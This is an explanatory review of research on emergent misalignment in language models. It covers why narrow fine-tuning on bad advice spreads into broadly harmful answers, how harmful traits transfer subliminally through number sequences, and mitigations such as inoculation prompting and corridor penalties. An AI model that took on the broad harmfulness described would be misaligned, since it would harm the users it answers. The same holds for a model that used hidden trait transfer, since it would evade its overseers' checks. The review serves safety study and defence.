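A model trained on bad medical advice also gives bad advice on other subjects, though in principle it could do so only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, first published in 2025. To obtain a narrow model for comparison, they added a penalty to the loss when the model's answers on other subjects moved away from the original model's. This produced a narrow model, which shows that gradient descent can reach the narrow solution.

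They then compared the two solutions and found that, for the same size of weight change, the general one had a lower loss on the medical data. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* also highlights this finding. The general solution was also more stable, in that random perturbations raised its loss less. When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model drifted back to the general one.

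This resembles the implicit bias of linear models. Suppose that the score of a bad medical answer is 3g + n, where the weight g affects answers on every subject and the weight n affects only medical answers. Changing g alone to 0.33, or n alone to 1, would give a score of 1. Gradient descent from zero reaches that score at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1, so nine tenths of it comes from g, which also affects other subjects.

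In the toy model, whether the solution drifts depends on the loss function. With the squared loss, the gradient is zero at the narrow solution (0, 1), so training would stay there after the penalty is removed. With the logistic loss, the gradient never vanishes, and every further step moves along (3, 1), towards the general solution. The observed drift is therefore expected if the loss can still fall.

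But the explanation depends on the factor of 3, which no theory predicted. Soligo and colleagues measured which solution was more efficient only after they had found both. Their experiment adds to the original finding, because they changed the training and saw the model return to the general solution. Still, it does not explain why a direction for general harmfulness is efficient while one for, say, careless programming is not. The answer presumably lies in pretraining. An account based on volume would face the same problem, since someone would have to measure how much parameter space each solution occupies. Simon and colleagues aim for their theory to provide rigorous foundations for safety research, but it mostly describes coarse statistics, which do not distinguish one unwanted trait from another.

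There may also be no single general solution. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted a direction for misalignment from the activations of models trained on different datasets. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
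| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This is evidence against the idea that all such training finds the same broad solution, though a broad solution could still be more efficient for a given dataset.

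### Forecasting the spread before training

Li and colleagues also tried to predict which questions would receive harmful answers. They ran the original model on the training data and 822 test questions, recorded its internal activations, and measured how far each question's activations were from the training data's average. Then they fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Answers to questions closer to the training data tended to be more harmful, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

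This is a forecast in the sense that the distances come from the model before fine-tuning. However, the correlation looks stronger because it is calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and uses the layer that gave the best result in each case. The automated judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with human scores. For three of the four datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the effect. The method predicts where harmful answers will appear once researchers know that the training causes harm, but it does not predict from the data alone that harmfulness is the trait that will spread.

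The distance account suggests that the form of the data should matter as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice and unpopular tastes as code, and insecure code as advice. Presenting the same content as code rather than advice reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. A developer could therefore limit the spread of misalignment by presenting training data as code, but only if the model does not need to learn from conversations.

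### Limiting the spread during training

Choosing the data is difficult when the harmful signal has no visible content, as in subliminal learning. Liu and colleagues sorted the number sequences by how strongly they favoured the teacher's prompt and trained students on six equal groups. For Qwen and a preference for owls, transfer fell sharply from the highest group to the lower ones, but for Llama and harmful answers, transfer hardly differed between groups. Sorting also requires the teacher's prompt, which a developer who suspects a hidden trait may not have.

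Changing the training prompt avoids discarding data. In inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues proposed in 2025, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. They reported that the model then shows the behaviour less often. The one-step decomposition suggests a reason. If the instruction raises the probability of an insecure answer from 0.1 to 0.8, the error signal for that answer shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2, so training should change the weights less. However, a similar prompt may still bring out the behaviour, and the wolf experiment shows how completely a prompt can hide a trait.

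Other methods constrain the updates themselves. Liu and colleagues calculate a number c from the probabilities that the student gives to a fixed set of answers, which measures how far it has moved towards a chosen trait. They then add to the loss

λ[max(0, c − c₁)² + max(0, c₀ − c)²].

The penalty is zero while c stays between c₀ and c₁, so training is free to fit the data within that range. The table compares this "corridor" with the two methods that Kitkana and Arora tested on MNIST. All rates are percentages. The MNIST rates are the student's accuracy on digits, where 10 per cent means no transfer.

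| Method | Trait | Ordinary training | With the method | Loss of accuracy on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, Qwen | harmful answers | 29.5 | 6.4 | none |
| Corridor, Qwen | owls | 30.7 | 1.7 | 0.08 points |
| Corridor, Llama | owls | 17.8 | 0.6 | 4.3 points |
| Removing the trait's gradient, MNIST | digits | 55.3 | 10.1 | none visible |
| Penalty for leaving the original model, fading to zero, MNIST | digits | 55.3 | 49.0 | not reported |

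The fading penalty only delayed the transfer, which sped up again as the penalty weakened. In the Qwen experiment, a general penalty on changes to the model's predictions could match the corridor's reduction in harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy on the number task by about 12 points. A targeted constraint sacrifices less accuracy because it leaves most directions free, but researchers have to specify the trait. On MNIST, removing the trait's gradient required labelled digits, which the student was not supposed to see.

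A constraint on one direction may also fail over a longer training run. Liu and colleagues cite BLOCK-EM, a 2026 method that restrains selected internal features associated with emergent misalignment. It suppressed the harmful behaviour in short runs, but the behaviour later returned, apparently through features the method did not restrain.
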